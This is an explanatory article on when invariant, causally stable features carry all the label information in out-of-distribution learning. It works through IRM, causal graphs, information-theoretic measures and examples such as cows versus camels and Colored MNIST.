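# Fully informative invariant features: when a model that uses only causally stable features loses no predictive information

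## Invariant features, spurious features and what it means to lose no information

In machine learning, a feature is *invariant* if its relation to the label stays the same wherever the data come from. It is *spurious* if it correlates with the label in some places but that relation changes in others. In a photograph of a cow, the animal's shape is an invariant feature and the green pasture behind it is a spurious one. A model that predicts from invariant features alone should keep working when the photographs come from somewhere new.

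Ignoring part of the input can reduce accuracy, though, and how much depends on what that part contains. Invariant features are called *fully informative* (FIIF) when they contain everything in the input that bears on the label. A model that uses only these features loses no predictive information. If the rest of the input holds further information about the label, the invariant features are only *partially informative* (PIIF). *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) used the distinction to explain why methods built on invariance worked on some benchmarks and failed on others. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (Halder, Dissanayake and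 Dutta, 2025) still use it for models that classify graphs, such as the structures of molecules.

### Environments

The standard illustration is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which a neural network learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can reach a low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. A network that does this misclassifies an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

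An *environment* is one source or setting of data, such as a country, a hospital or a camera location, with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. In the thought experiment, 80% of the cows in one environment stand in pastures, and 90% in another, where the photographs come from a different country. The background correlates strongly with the label in both, but the small difference in strength indicates that the background is unstable. Common practice is to shuffle data from different environments together, which hides such differences. For example, the handwritten digits in the original NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of the popular MNIST version shuffled them so that the training and test sets would hold similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling brings the two sets closer together but discards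 the information about what is stable from writer to writer.

Some later papers, including one by Ahuja and colleagues, describe the cow-and-camel network as real and credit it to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). Beery and colleagues did not train such a network. They showed the output of a commercial image tagger, ClarifAI, on three photographs of cows. The tagger returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence for the cow in a pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for two cows at the seaside.

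Their main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that biologists set up to take a picture when an animal passes. A classifier trained on images from one group of locations in the American Southwest misclassified 19% of new images from those locations and 41% of images from locations absent from its training data. The mix of species was similar in the two groups, so a difference in species probably does not explain the gap. The background also seems to explain only part of it. When the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at the training locations.

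Those results are eight years old, and models have changed a great deal since, but the problem remains. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports that after training on African camera-trap images, a version of CLIP (a model that matches images with text) reached 84.77% accuracy on African images and 16.17% on American ones. The species also differ between the two continents, so the drop reflects a change of task as well as a change of background. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) provides a cleaner test, covering 194 image-and-text models. One of its benchmarks, UrbanCars, consists of composite pictures in which a city car or a country car appears against a city or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. Models are scored on *worst-group accuracy*, their accuracy on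 the combination of car, background and object they handle worst. Model size correlated well with accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition (a rank correlation of 0.68), but hardly at all with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (0.05). Training set size correlated better with worst-group accuracy (0.41), and careful selection of the training data also helped. None of the models had more than 3.6 billion parameters, so the study does not show what happens in much larger systems.

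A model may do badly on pictures with unusual backgrounds for reasons unrelated to the background, such as the pictures showing species that are easy to confuse. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) raises this objection against a benchmark that sorts animal photographs into easy and hard sets by how well CLIP does on them. The objection largely doesn't apply to UrbanCars, because its makers varied the background and the object separately from the car.

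*Out-of-distribution generalization* means performing well in environments not used in training. It is usually measured by performance in the worst environment. Let R^e(f) be the average loss, or *risk*, of a predictor f in environment e. The aim is to find the f that minimizes the largest R^e(f) over a stated set of environments. By this measure, a diagnostic model that is right 95% of the time in nine hospitals and 10% of the time in a tenth has an accuracy of 10%.

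The set of environments has to be limited because, as Ahuja and colleagues point out, for any predictor of a yes-or-no label one can imagine an environment in which every label is the opposite of the predictor's output, so its error is 100%. The usual restriction is that the relation between the invariant features and the label stays fixed while the rest of the distribution can shift.

### Ordinary training and the idea of invariance

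Ordinary training is called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). It pools all the training data and minimizes the average loss, ignoring which environment each example came from. If the two countries in the thought experiment supply equal numbers of cow pictures, 85% of those pictures contain a pasture, and the average loss does not show that this pattern is less reliable than the animal's shape.

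Arjovsky and colleagues proposed an alternative called *invariant risk minimization*, or IRM. It keeps the training environments separate and looks for a representation of the input (a set of features computed from it) on which the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. The probability that a green picture shows a cow differs between the two countries, so no single way of predicting from the background is exactly right in both. The probability that a cow-shaped animal is a cow is the same in both, so a representation that keeps the shape and drops the background would satisfy the requirement. IRM needs training data sorted by environment, which Qiu and colleagues describe as costly to obtain, and its invariance requirement is weakest where the invariant features are fully informative.

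### Information in bits

Claude Shannon's information theory provides a way to measure how informative a feature is. The *entropy* of a variable Y, written H(Y), is the average uncertainty about its value. If its values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the outcome, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

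The *mutual information* I(Y;S) = H(Y) − H(Y|S) is the amount by which learning S reduces uncertainty about Y, where H(Y|S) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning S. It is zero exactly when Y and S are independent. The *conditional mutual information* I(Y;S|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,S) is the further reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning S when C is already known.

One of these quantities can be positive while the other is zero. Suppose two newspapers print the same agency report of an election. A reader who has seen neither can learn about the election from either paper, but a reader who has finished one learns nothing new from the other.

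### The definition

Ahuja and colleagues define an *invariant feature map* as a function Φ* that takes the input X and returns features C = Φ*(X) that meet two conditions. The expected label given C must be the same in every environment, and C must be related to the label. Without the second condition, an empty set of features would qualify, because a prediction that uses no features is stable. A *spurious feature map* returns features S that are related to the label in at least some environments, but the expected label given S differs between environments.

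The invariant features are fully informative if, in every environment, the label Y is independent of the whole input X given Φ*(X). They are partially informative if this independence fails in at least one environment.

The same condition reads I(Y;X) = I(Y;C): the invariant features carry as much information about the label as the entire input does. To see that the two statements agree, note that C is computed from X, so the information in X splits into two parts:

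I(Y;X) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;X|C).

The last term is zero exactly when Y and X are independent given C. If the input is a one-to-one mixture of invariant and spurious features, then X and the pair (C, S) determine each other, and the term equals I(Y;S|C). In that case, a model that ignores S loses no predictive information exactly when I(Y;S|C) is zero.

Invariant features are fully informative if the rest of the input would not improve the prediction, even if the label is so noisy that no feature predicts it well. Whether this condition holds also depends on which features C includes. *DivIL* (2025) counts any subset of the underlying features as an invariant feature if it keeps its predictive power in both training and test data, so a cow's horns would qualify by themselves. Horns leave out the rest of the animal, so a test for lost information makes sense only if C stands for all the invariant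 features together. Invariant features are causes of the label in many examples from the literature, but they don't have to be, and Ahuja and colleagues note exceptions.

### A spurious feature that adds nothing

Let C be 1 for the shape of a cow and 0 for the shape of a camel, with equal probability. The label Y equals C. The background S also equals C, except for random errors 10% of the time. This is a two-dimensional example from Ahuja and colleagues, with their parameter for the strength of the spurious correlation set to 0.9.

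Before anyone looks at the picture, the uncertainty about Y is 1 bit. Someone who sees only the background can name the animal with 90% accuracy, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the background carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the label. Someone who has seen the animal has no uncertainty about Y left. The background then adds no information, so I(Y;S|C) = 0. Halder and colleagues separate the information that a variable alone provides from the information it shares with another. In their terms, the 0.53 bits are redundant, and the background has no unique information about the label.

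In an environment where the background is wrong 90% of the time, with cows on sand and camels on grass, a predictor that uses C is still right every time, but the accuracy of one that uses S drops from 90% to 10%. The predictor that uses S would not do better than the one that uses C in any environment.

Noise in the label does not change this. Suppose annotators make mistakes unrelated to the background, so that Y differs from C in 25% of cases. The shape now carries only 0.19 bits about the label and allows 75% accuracy, which is the most any predictor can achieve with this input. The background carries 0.12 bits by itself but still adds nothing to the shape, because it is an imperfect copy of C and contains no information about the annotators' mistakes.

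### A spurious feature that adds a great deal

Changing only S turns this into the partially informative case. C is still a fair coin and 25% of labels still differ from it, but S now copies the *label*, including its mistakes, and differs from it 10% of the time.

The shape carries 0.19 bits about the label, as before, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Adding the background reduces this to 0.40 bits, because the background often matches the label when the shape does not. So I(Y;S|C) is 0.41 bits, more than twice the information in the invariant feature. Halder and colleagues use a similar example to show that in the partially informative case a spurious feature can carry more information about the label than the invariant one, or less, or the same amount.

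When shape and background agree, the best guess is the value they share, which is right 96% of the time. When they disagree, the background is right in three cases out of four. The best predictor therefore always gives the same answer as the background, and the shape only changes how confident it should be. This predictor is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for one that uses only the shape. In an environment where the background is wrong 90% of the time, the first predictor's accuracy falls to 10%, while the shape-only predictor's stays at 75%.

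| | Y = C; S copies C | Y is C with 25% flips; S copies C | Y is C with 25% flips; S copies Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about Y in C | 1.00 bit | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Information about Y in S alone | 0.53 bits | 0.12 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Information that S adds to C | 0 | 0 | 0.41 bits |
| Best accuracy from C alone | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Best accuracy from C and S together | 100% | 75% | 90% |
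| Accuracy of S alone if its flip rate becomes 90% | 10% | 30% | 10% |

Colored MNIST, the best-known benchmark in this field, is nearly the same example with real images. Arjovsky and colleagues labeled each handwritten digit by whether it was below 5, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They colored each image red or green according to its final label, but reversed the color 20% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% at test. Their network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test under ERM, close to what a predictor would get from color alone. Under IRM, it scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test. The best possible invariant predictor scores 75% in all three environments.

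In both the first and last columns of the table, the background disagrees with the label 10% of the time and carries 0.53 bits about it, so data on backgrounds and labels alone could not distinguish the two cases. Yet in one case the background adds no information about the label once the animal is known, while in the other it predicts the label better than the animal does, as long as the environment does not change. The strength of the correlation between a spurious feature and the label therefore does not show how much a model would lose by ignoring that feature. The loss depends on whether the feature contains information about the label that the invariant features lack.

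### Four views of what to do

Four views recur in the literature on how a model should treat spurious features. The first, held by Ahuja and colleagues, is to require the model's features to be invariant across environments and to add an *information bottleneck*, a penalty that pushes the model to keep as little of the input as it can while still predicting the label. The second is that ordinary training is sound and leans towards spurious features because of particular biases, which can be found and corrected. The third is to use spurious features deliberately while adjusting to each new environment, because 0.41 bits is a lot of information to discard. The fourth is that it is often impossible to tell from the training data which features are invariant or how much information they leave out, so the answer has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the labels were produced.

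When the background copies the shape, all four can agree that the ideal predictor uses only the shape, and the argument is over how to train a model to do this. When the background copies the label, they can disagree about which predictor is ideal, since a user who expects the background to stay 90% reliable should want a predictor that uses it, while one who fears the reversal should not.

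## The conditions under which invariant features carry all the label information

A background can become correlated with a label in more than one way. If the correlation arises because cows live where grass grows, the background adds no information about the label beyond what the animal's shape provides. But it can add a great deal if an experimenter colors each picture according to its label. Causal graphs help distinguish these cases because they show every path through which the label and the background can become dependent.

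### Reading independence from a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. The graph summarizes a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms are independent of one another. If the animal's shape C is the only direct cause of the label Y, the equation for the label is Y = f(C, N), where the noise term N represents everything else that affects the label, such as an annotator's mistakes.

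Environments change the equations for some variables, but *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) assumes that no environment changes the equation for the label Y or the distribution of its noise. This assumption, known as *modularity*, is why causes of the label can serve as invariant features. One environment may have more cows than another, but the probability of each label given its direct causes stays the same.

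A *path* is any chain of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A variable on a path is a *collider* if the arrows on both sides point into it, as K is in Y → K ← S. Knowing the value of a non-collider blocks the path. A collider blocks the path unless its value or the value of one of its effects is known. For example, if a college admits applicants for either high grades or athletic talent, the two can be unrelated among applicants but negatively related among its students.

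If the known variables block every path between Y and S, then Y and S are independent given those variables. This rule is called *d-separation*. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) gives versions of it that also cover hidden causes and feedback loops. If a path is open, Y and S are usually dependent, but there are exceptions, such as when two effects cancel exactly. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses the term *faithfulness* for the assumption that there are no such exceptions.

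The table applies the rule to eight ways the data could arise. U is a hidden cause, and K is selection into the data set. K's value is always known because the data include only selected examples.

| How the data arise | Path between Y and S | Once C is known |
|---|---|---|
| C causes Y and S | Y ← C → S | Blocked |
| S causes C, and C causes Y | Y ← C ← S | Blocked |
| C causes Y; U causes C and S | Y ← C ← U → S | Blocked |
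| C causes Y; selection depends on C and S | Y ← C → K ← S | Blocked |
| C causes Y, and Y causes S | Y → S | Open |
| C causes Y; U causes Y and S | Y ← U → S | Open |
| C causes Y; selection depends on Y and S | Y → K ← S | Open |
| Y causes C and S | Y → S | Open |

### When the invariant features are fully informative

In the first four rows, every path from the label to the background runs through the animal, and the animal is not a collider on any of them. Once the animal is known, the background therefore adds no information about the label. This holds regardless of why animals and backgrounds go together. Cows may seek out grass, a region's climate may determine both its livestock and its landscape, or a picture agency may throw away photographs of cows on beaches.

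In Ahuja and colleagues' model of the fully informative case, the label is obtained by applying a threshold to a weighted sum of the invariant features C and then flipping the result with some probability q below one half. The flips are independent of C and the spurious features S jointly. The model leaves the relation between C and S open, so it covers all fully informative cases. *Feature Matching Intervention* (Li and Xie, 2025) uses the same equation but requires the flips to be independent of C only. S can therefore depend on the flips, so this version also covers the partially informative case.

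Many papers draw only two graphs, one with an arrow from C to S and one with an arrow from Y to S. Li and Xie explain why. Under Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, if Y and S are dependent, then S causes Y, Y causes S, or the two have a common cause. Li and Xie assume that S does not cause Y, that C is the only direct cause of the label Y, and that there are no hidden variables, which leaves those two graphs. Their argument holds under these assumptions, but hidden causes and sample selection are common in real data, and neither graph represents them.

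There is one more case in which the condition holds, and no graph shows it. If Y is a deterministic function of C, nothing about the label remains uncertain once C is known, so there is nothing left for S to add. In symbols,

I(Y;S|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,S) ≤ H(Y|C),

and H(Y|C) is zero. This is true even if Y causes S. In a version of Colored MNIST without the 25% of flipped labels, the color could still follow the label, but the digit would determine the label exactly and the color would add nothing.

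When labels are noisy, the inequality still limits how much information any spurious feature can add. With 25% of labels flipped, the limit is 0.81 bits, and the background that copied the label in the earlier example added 0.41 bits. With 1% flipped, the limit is 0.08 bits.

When C causes Y, the partially informative case requires label noise, though published definitions often leave it out. Halder and colleagues write the case as Y = f(C) and S = g(Y, E), where E is the environment, and say they omit noise for simplicity. Taken literally, these equations make Y a function of C, so they describe *fully* informative features.

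### When they are only partially informative

If Y causes S, as in Colored MNIST, conditioning on C cannot block the direct path from the label to the spurious feature. S can then contain information about any label noise that C does not capture.

A hidden common cause of Y and S has a similar effect but can be harder to notice. Suppose that annotators confuse cows and camels in poor light, which also darkens the picture. Let 25% of the labels be wrong, and let a feature S indicate whether the label is wrong, with a 10% error rate. If cows and camels are equally common and equally likely to be mislabeled, S alone carries no information about whether the label is "cow", so a search for features correlated with the label would miss it. Once the shape is known, however, S adds 0.41 bits of information about the label, because it indicates when the label is likely to contradict the shape.

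Hidden causes can also undermine the invariance of C. If poor light is more common in one country than in another, the rate of mistakes differs, and so does the probability of each label given the shape. Modularity rules this out by treating the hidden cause as part of the label's noise, whose distribution must stay fixed. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) note that when a hidden cause interacts with the stable features, their relation to the label can differ in every environment, and in that case it is impossible to learn to predict in new ones.

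Selection on Y and S opens a path between them through a collider. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a data set that contains only movies with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror movies do, genre and rating become associated in the sample. As a numerical example, suppose a fair coin flip, independent of everything else, determines each picture's background, and a curator keeps 90% of the pictures in which the background matches the label and 10% of those in which it doesn't. In the sample, the background disagrees with the label 10% of the time and adds 0.41 bits of information about the label beyond what the shape provides. The sample has the same joint distribution as one in which the label caused the background.

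If C and S are both effects of Y, each provides separate evidence about it, much as a fever and a cough do about an illness. If the shape differs from Y 25% of the time and the background 10% of the time, with independent errors, the joint distribution is the same as before and the background again adds 0.41 bits. The condition therefore generally fails here, but it holds if C identifies Y exactly, or if Y affects S only through C (Y → C → S), because knowing C then blocks the path.

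The environment can be added to these graphs as a variable E with an arrow into S. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Fake OOD Invariance* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) works out the consequences for each graph. If Y causes S, then S is a collider on the path Y → S ← E, so the label is independent of the environment given C alone but not given C and S together. If C causes both Y and S, the path is Y ← C → S ← E. Conditioning on S opens this path at S, but conditioning on C still blocks it, so the label is independent of the environment given both. The pair then has a stable relation to the label although S alone does not, which makes the fully informative case difficult for training methods that look for stability.

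### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features matters for more than the spurious features. Schölkopf and colleagues distinguish *causal* prediction, where the input causes the output, from *anticausal* prediction, where the output causes the input. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) writes causal prediction as Y = f(X, N), with every feature a cause of the label, and anticausal prediction as X = f(Y, N), with every feature an effect of the label.

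Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect is independent of the distribution of the cause, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. Their example is RNA splicing, in which a cell cuts and rejoins the RNA copy of a gene. The basic mechanism may be much the same across species, even though the genetic sequences have different statistics. If X causes Y, then P(Y|X) should stay the same when the distribution of X changes. If Y causes X, then P(X|Y) is the stable quantity, and P(Y|X) depends on how common each label is.

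Suppose an animal's shape matches its label 75% of the time in a data set where half the animals are cows. If the shape causes the label, a cow-shaped animal still has a 75% chance of being labeled "cow" in a new environment where the share of cow-shaped animals rises to 80%. If instead the label causes the shape and the share of cows rises to 80%, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a cow-shaped animal is a cow as 0.8 × 0.75 / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25), or 92%. In this second, anticausal case, the shape is an invariant feature only if the label frequencies stay fixed or the predictor corrects for the change.

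As a rough guide, in causal prediction, features that do not cause the label are redundant unless the label, or part of its noise, affects them or the selection of the sample. In anticausal prediction, each additional effect of the label usually adds information, so the invariant features usually carry only part of the label information.

Whether invariant features carry all the label information can depend on what the label means, even within the same data set. Schölkopf and colleagues treat handwritten digits as anticausal, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Ahuja and colleagues treat the label as a response to the image, because an annotator looks at the digit and writes down what it is. Other traces of the writer's intention in the image could help to recover Y from an ambiguous scrawl if Y is that intention, but not if Y is the answer of an annotator who attended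 only to the digit.

The causal direction should also affect whether extra unlabeled inputs improve prediction. They should not help a causal prediction, since P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X), but they may help an anticausal one. Schölkopf and colleagues compared results from three earlier studies and found support for this, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results for language tasks. These results support the distinction between causal and anticausal prediction, but they are not direct evidence of how much predictive information spurious features add.

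### The Markov blanket and its stable part

The *Markov blanket* of Y is the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes Y independent of all the others, so a predictor of Y needs only the variables in the blanket. In a causal graph without hidden variables or loops, the blanket consists of the direct causes of Y, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

Part of Y's Markov blanket may be unstable. In *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) define the *stable blanket*, which lies between the direct causes and the full Markov blanket. They exclude every direct effect of Y that the environments alter, and everything downstream of those effects. The stable blanket is the smallest set of the remaining variables that makes Y independent of the other remaining ones. They prove that a regression on this set has the smallest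 mean squared error among regressions that carry over to new environments.

Invariant features need not be causes of Y. An effect of Y that no environment alters also belongs to the stable blanket, and leaving it out would discard usable information. The invariant features are fully informative when, in every environment, the stable blanket makes Y independent of the rest of the Markov blanket. If faithfulness holds, this means the two blankets are the same. In Xiang's example graph, the Markov blanket has six variables and the stable blanket has four, so a stable predictor loses whatever information the other two add.

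Pfister and colleagues provide an example in which one can calculate the loss. Let X₁ cause Y and let Y cause X₂:

Y = X₁ + ε_Y, X₂ = Y + I + ε₂.

X₁ and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and I is a constant that differs between environments. The stable blanket is X₁, and the Markov blanket is X₁ and X₂. Within one environment, the best regression on X₁ alone has a mean squared error of 1, and adding X₂ reduces it to 0.5. If the variables are normally distributed, this is 0.5 bits of extra information. But if both regressions are fitted where I = 0 and then used where I = 10, the error rises to 25.5 for the regression on both variables and stays at 1 for the regression on X₁ alone. Training on several environments together reduces the weight on X₂ to 1/(2 + Var(I)), where Var(I) is the variance of I across them, so the weight shrinks as the environments become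 more varied but never reaches zero.

Xiang shows that if a hidden variable belongs to the blanket, simply dropping it can lose information about Y and make the remaining predictors unstable. Observed variables may then have to replace it, even if they have no direct connection to Y. Some graphs have no stable set of predictors.

### When the features themselves are measured with error

The animal's true shape can be a hidden variable of this kind. So far C has stood for the shape itself, but a model has access only to what the picture shows of it.

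In the earlier example where Y = C and the background copied the shape with 10% errors, the background added no information about the label. Now suppose the photograph is blurred, so that the best available reading of the shape, Ĉ, is also wrong 10% of the time, with errors independent of those in the background. Knowing Ĉ leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label. Knowing the background as well leaves 0.26, so the background adds 0.21 bits.

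The graph shows why. The path from the label to the background still runs through C, but nobody knows C, and knowing an imperfect copy of it does not block the path. The background serves as a second measurement of the same animal. With independent errors of a in the shape reading and b in the background, it adds

I(Y;S|Ĉ) = h(a + b − 2ab) − h(b),

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If b is 10%, the background adds nothing when the shape is perfectly clear, 0.02 bits when the reading is wrong 1% of the time, 0.12 bits at 5% and 0.41 bits at 25%.

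Random mistakes in the label don't make a copy of C useful to someone who already knows C, but mistakes in measuring C make any other copy of it useful.

The 0.21 bits do not improve accuracy in this example. When the two readings agree, which happens 82% of the time, their shared answer is right 98.8% of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. A predictor that uses both is right 90% of the time, the same as one that uses Ĉ alone. Using both only helps identify which predictions are more reliable.

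That confidence becomes harmful if the background changes. The harm can be measured with log loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability that a predictor assigns to the correct label. In training, using both features instead of Ĉ alone lowers log loss from 0.47 to 0.26. In an environment where the background is wrong 90% of the time, it rises to 1.39, because when the two readings agree, the predictor is still 98.8% sure but is now right only half the time. The predictor that uses Ĉ alone stays at 0.47.

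Ahuja and colleagues think human labels make the invariant features fully informative, and they mention blurred objects as a rare exception. In their exception, the *annotator* cannot make out the object and relies on the background, which then affects the label directly and opens the path S → Y. In the example above, by contrast, the annotator may have stood in front of the animal and labeled it perfectly, and the condition fails only because the model has a worse view.

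The definition of fully informative features uses a map Φ* applied to the input, so it already accounts for shape information missing from the picture, which no map can recover. Even when the picture is perfectly sharp, training can produce a network whose internal representation captures the shape only roughly. The background then provides label information that the representation lacks, even though it adds none to the shape itself.

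### Splitting the information into four parts

The background in the blurred photograph adds 0.21 bits, yet everything it reveals on its own could also come from the shape reading, which has the same error rate. *Partial information decomposition* separates these two facts. Halder and colleagues apply it to invariant and spurious features, dividing the information that C and S together carry about Y into four non-negative parts:

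I(Y;C,S) = Uni(Y:C|S) + Uni(Y:S|C) + Red(Y:C,S) + Syn(Y:C,S).

The *unique* information in C is available only from C, and the unique information in S only from S. *Redundant* information is available from either feature, and *synergy* only from the two in combination. Each feature alone carries its unique information plus the redundant information.

To define unique information, Halder and colleagues follow Bertschinger and colleagues (2014). Take every joint distribution Q of Y, C and S in which the pair (Y, C) and the pair (Y, S) are distributed as they are in reality. The features may be related to each other differently in each Q. The unique information in S is the smallest amount that S adds to C in any of these distributions:

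Uni(Y:S|C) = min over Q of I_Q(Y;S|C).

Their first lemma states that in the fully informative case S has no unique information about Y but may have redundant information. Y and S are then independent given C, so I(Y;S|C) = 0 in the real distribution. The unique information is the minimum of I(Y;S|C) over a set of distributions that includes the real one, so it is at most zero. Since it also cannot be negative, it is exactly zero. All of I(Y;S) is therefore redundant, and it is positive whenever S and Y are dependent. For example, the background that copied the shape had 0.53 bits of redundant information.

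The lemma does not work in reverse. What S adds to C is the sum of two parts,

I(Y;S|C) = Uni(Y:S|C) + Syn(Y:C,S),

and the invariant features are fully informative only if both are zero. In the blurred photograph, Ĉ and S have identical error rates, so one of the distributions Q makes them exact copies of each other, and in that distribution S adds nothing to Ĉ. Its unique information is therefore zero, and the 0.21 bits are entirely synergy. A test that looked only for unique information would wrongly classify this case as fully informative.

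The second lemma states that in the partially informative case either feature can be the more informative one. Halder and colleagues prove it with the model Y = C + N_c and S = Y + N_s, where the noise terms are independent and normal. Suppose C has variance 1 and N_c has variance 3. Then C carries ½ log₂(4/3) = 0.21 bits about Y. S carries 1.16 bits if N_s has variance 1, 0.21 bits (the same as C) if N_s has variance 12, and 0.05 bits if N_s has variance 60. Redundant information counts equally towards both totals, so the feature with more total information also has more unique information.

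In the earlier example, where the background copied the label, the decomposition gives 0.19 bits of redundant information, 0.34 bits unique to the background, 0.07 bits of synergy and none unique to the shape. A spurious feature can therefore make the invariant one look almost unnecessary during training. Halder and colleagues use redundant information as part of a training objective for graph models.

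### The "purely spurious" condition

Veitch and colleagues propose a condition that resembles full informativeness but is usually weaker. They start with a variable Z that should not influence a prediction. In one of their examples, the task is to predict from a product review's text whether readers will find it helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. A predictor is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if its output would have been the same had Z been different and everything else stayed fixed. Such a predictor can use only the part of the text that Z does not affect, written X_Z^⊥.

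Veitch and colleagues call the association between Y and Z *purely spurious* if Y is independent of X given Z and X_Z^⊥, the part of the text that Z does not affect. Once both are known, the text contains no further information about the label Y. This condition allows Z itself to be informative about the label, whereas full informativeness would require Y to be independent of X given the invariant features alone.

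An association can be purely spurious even when the invariant features are not fully informative, as with the curator who keeps pictures whose background matches the label. Let Z be the background, and let the input consist of the shape and the background. Once both are known, the input provides no further information about the label, so the association is purely spurious. But the background provides 0.41 bits of information about the label beyond what the shape provides, so the invariant features are only partially informative. Conversely, if X_Z^⊥ is fully informative and Z can be determined from the input, the association is always purely spurious.

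A correlation is not purely spurious when Z affects something that affects the label. Veitch and colleagues suggest that an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is therefore more helpful. The amount of detail depends on sentiment (Z), so a counterfactually invariant predictor cannot use it, even though detail would help predict the label everywhere.

The best counterfactually invariant predictor does not in general have the lowest worst-case loss. It does if the association is purely spurious and some further conditions hold, including that label frequencies stay fixed and that no value of Z determines the label. Ignoring Z then does not raise the worst-case loss. Full informativeness, by contrast, means that ignoring S does not raise the loss in any environment, including the training environments.

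The causal graph also determines how to train such a predictor. If the label causes the text, the predictor's output must be independent of Z among examples with the same label. If the text causes the label and a hidden cause links the label to Z, the output must be independent of Z overall. The second rule holds because the label is a collider on the path X_Z^⊥ → Y ← U → Z, so comparing examples with the same label would open the path.

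Veitch and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT, a 2018 language model, on Amazon reviews in which they controlled the association between sentiment and the label. Without a penalty for violating independence, accuracy fell steeply as the association reversed, dropping below chance in the helpfulness task. The penalty that matched the causal graph made accuracy much more stable, while a mismatched penalty could make a model more sensitive to changes in sentiment than no penalty. The stable models were somewhat less accurate on data like their training data, as expected when the feature they ignored carried information of its own.

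## Why an invariance constraint alone does not remove spurious features

Statisticians used invariance to look for causes before machine learning researchers used it to train models. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) assumed modularity, meaning that the label's relation to its direct causes is the same in every environment. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, tests whether a single linear regression on each subset of the observed variables, with the same noise distribution, fits the label in every environment. Under modularity, the set of direct causes passes this test. Other subsets can pass too, so the method selects as causes only the variables that belong to every passing subset. It may select none if the environments are too similar, but it rarely selects a variable that is not a cause.

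In one set of gene-knockout experiments, for example, the activity of a gene called YMR321C varied more when researchers had intervened on other genes than when they had not, so the empty subset failed the invariance test. The difference was no longer significant given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, so the subset containing only that gene passed.

This method can handle fully informative features. Suppose two countries differ both in their share of cows and in how often the background matches the animal. The shape alone passes, and so do the shape and background together, because a background that adds nothing to the shape gets a coefficient of zero. The background alone and the empty subset both fail. Only the shape belongs to both passing subsets, so the method correctly leaves out the background. But it needs shape and background as separate variables, and a photograph supplies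 only pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues also point out that the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of variables.

*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) gives a reason to predict from stable features, whether or not they are causes. It considers all environments in which the label Y has the same distribution given a set of features C, and proves that E[Y|C], the expected label given C, has the lowest worst-case squared error across them. For any such environment, there is another with the same joint distribution of C and Y in which the remaining features are pure noise. No predictor can beat E[Y|C] there, so using the other features cannot improve the worst case.

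Ahuja and colleagues prove a similar result for classification error that holds even when the invariant features are only partially informative. In the earlier example where the background copied the label, using the background raised accuracy from 75% to 90%. But if a coin flip chooses the background in some environment, no predictor can exceed 75% there. The shape-only predictor reaches 75% in every environment.

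The result depends on which environments are possible and how the predictor uses the stable features. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) constructs a case in which adding a stable feature to a predictor raises its worst-case loss. It proposes estimating the worst-case loss for each subset of the stable features and choosing the subset with the lowest estimate.

### The IRM objective and its guarantee

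Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to find stable features without knowing in advance which variables to test. Let Φ be the representation, w the classifier that uses it, and R^e the risk in environment e. IRM solves the following problem:

minimize Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w minimizing R^e(w̃∘Φ) over all classifiers w̃, in every training environment e.

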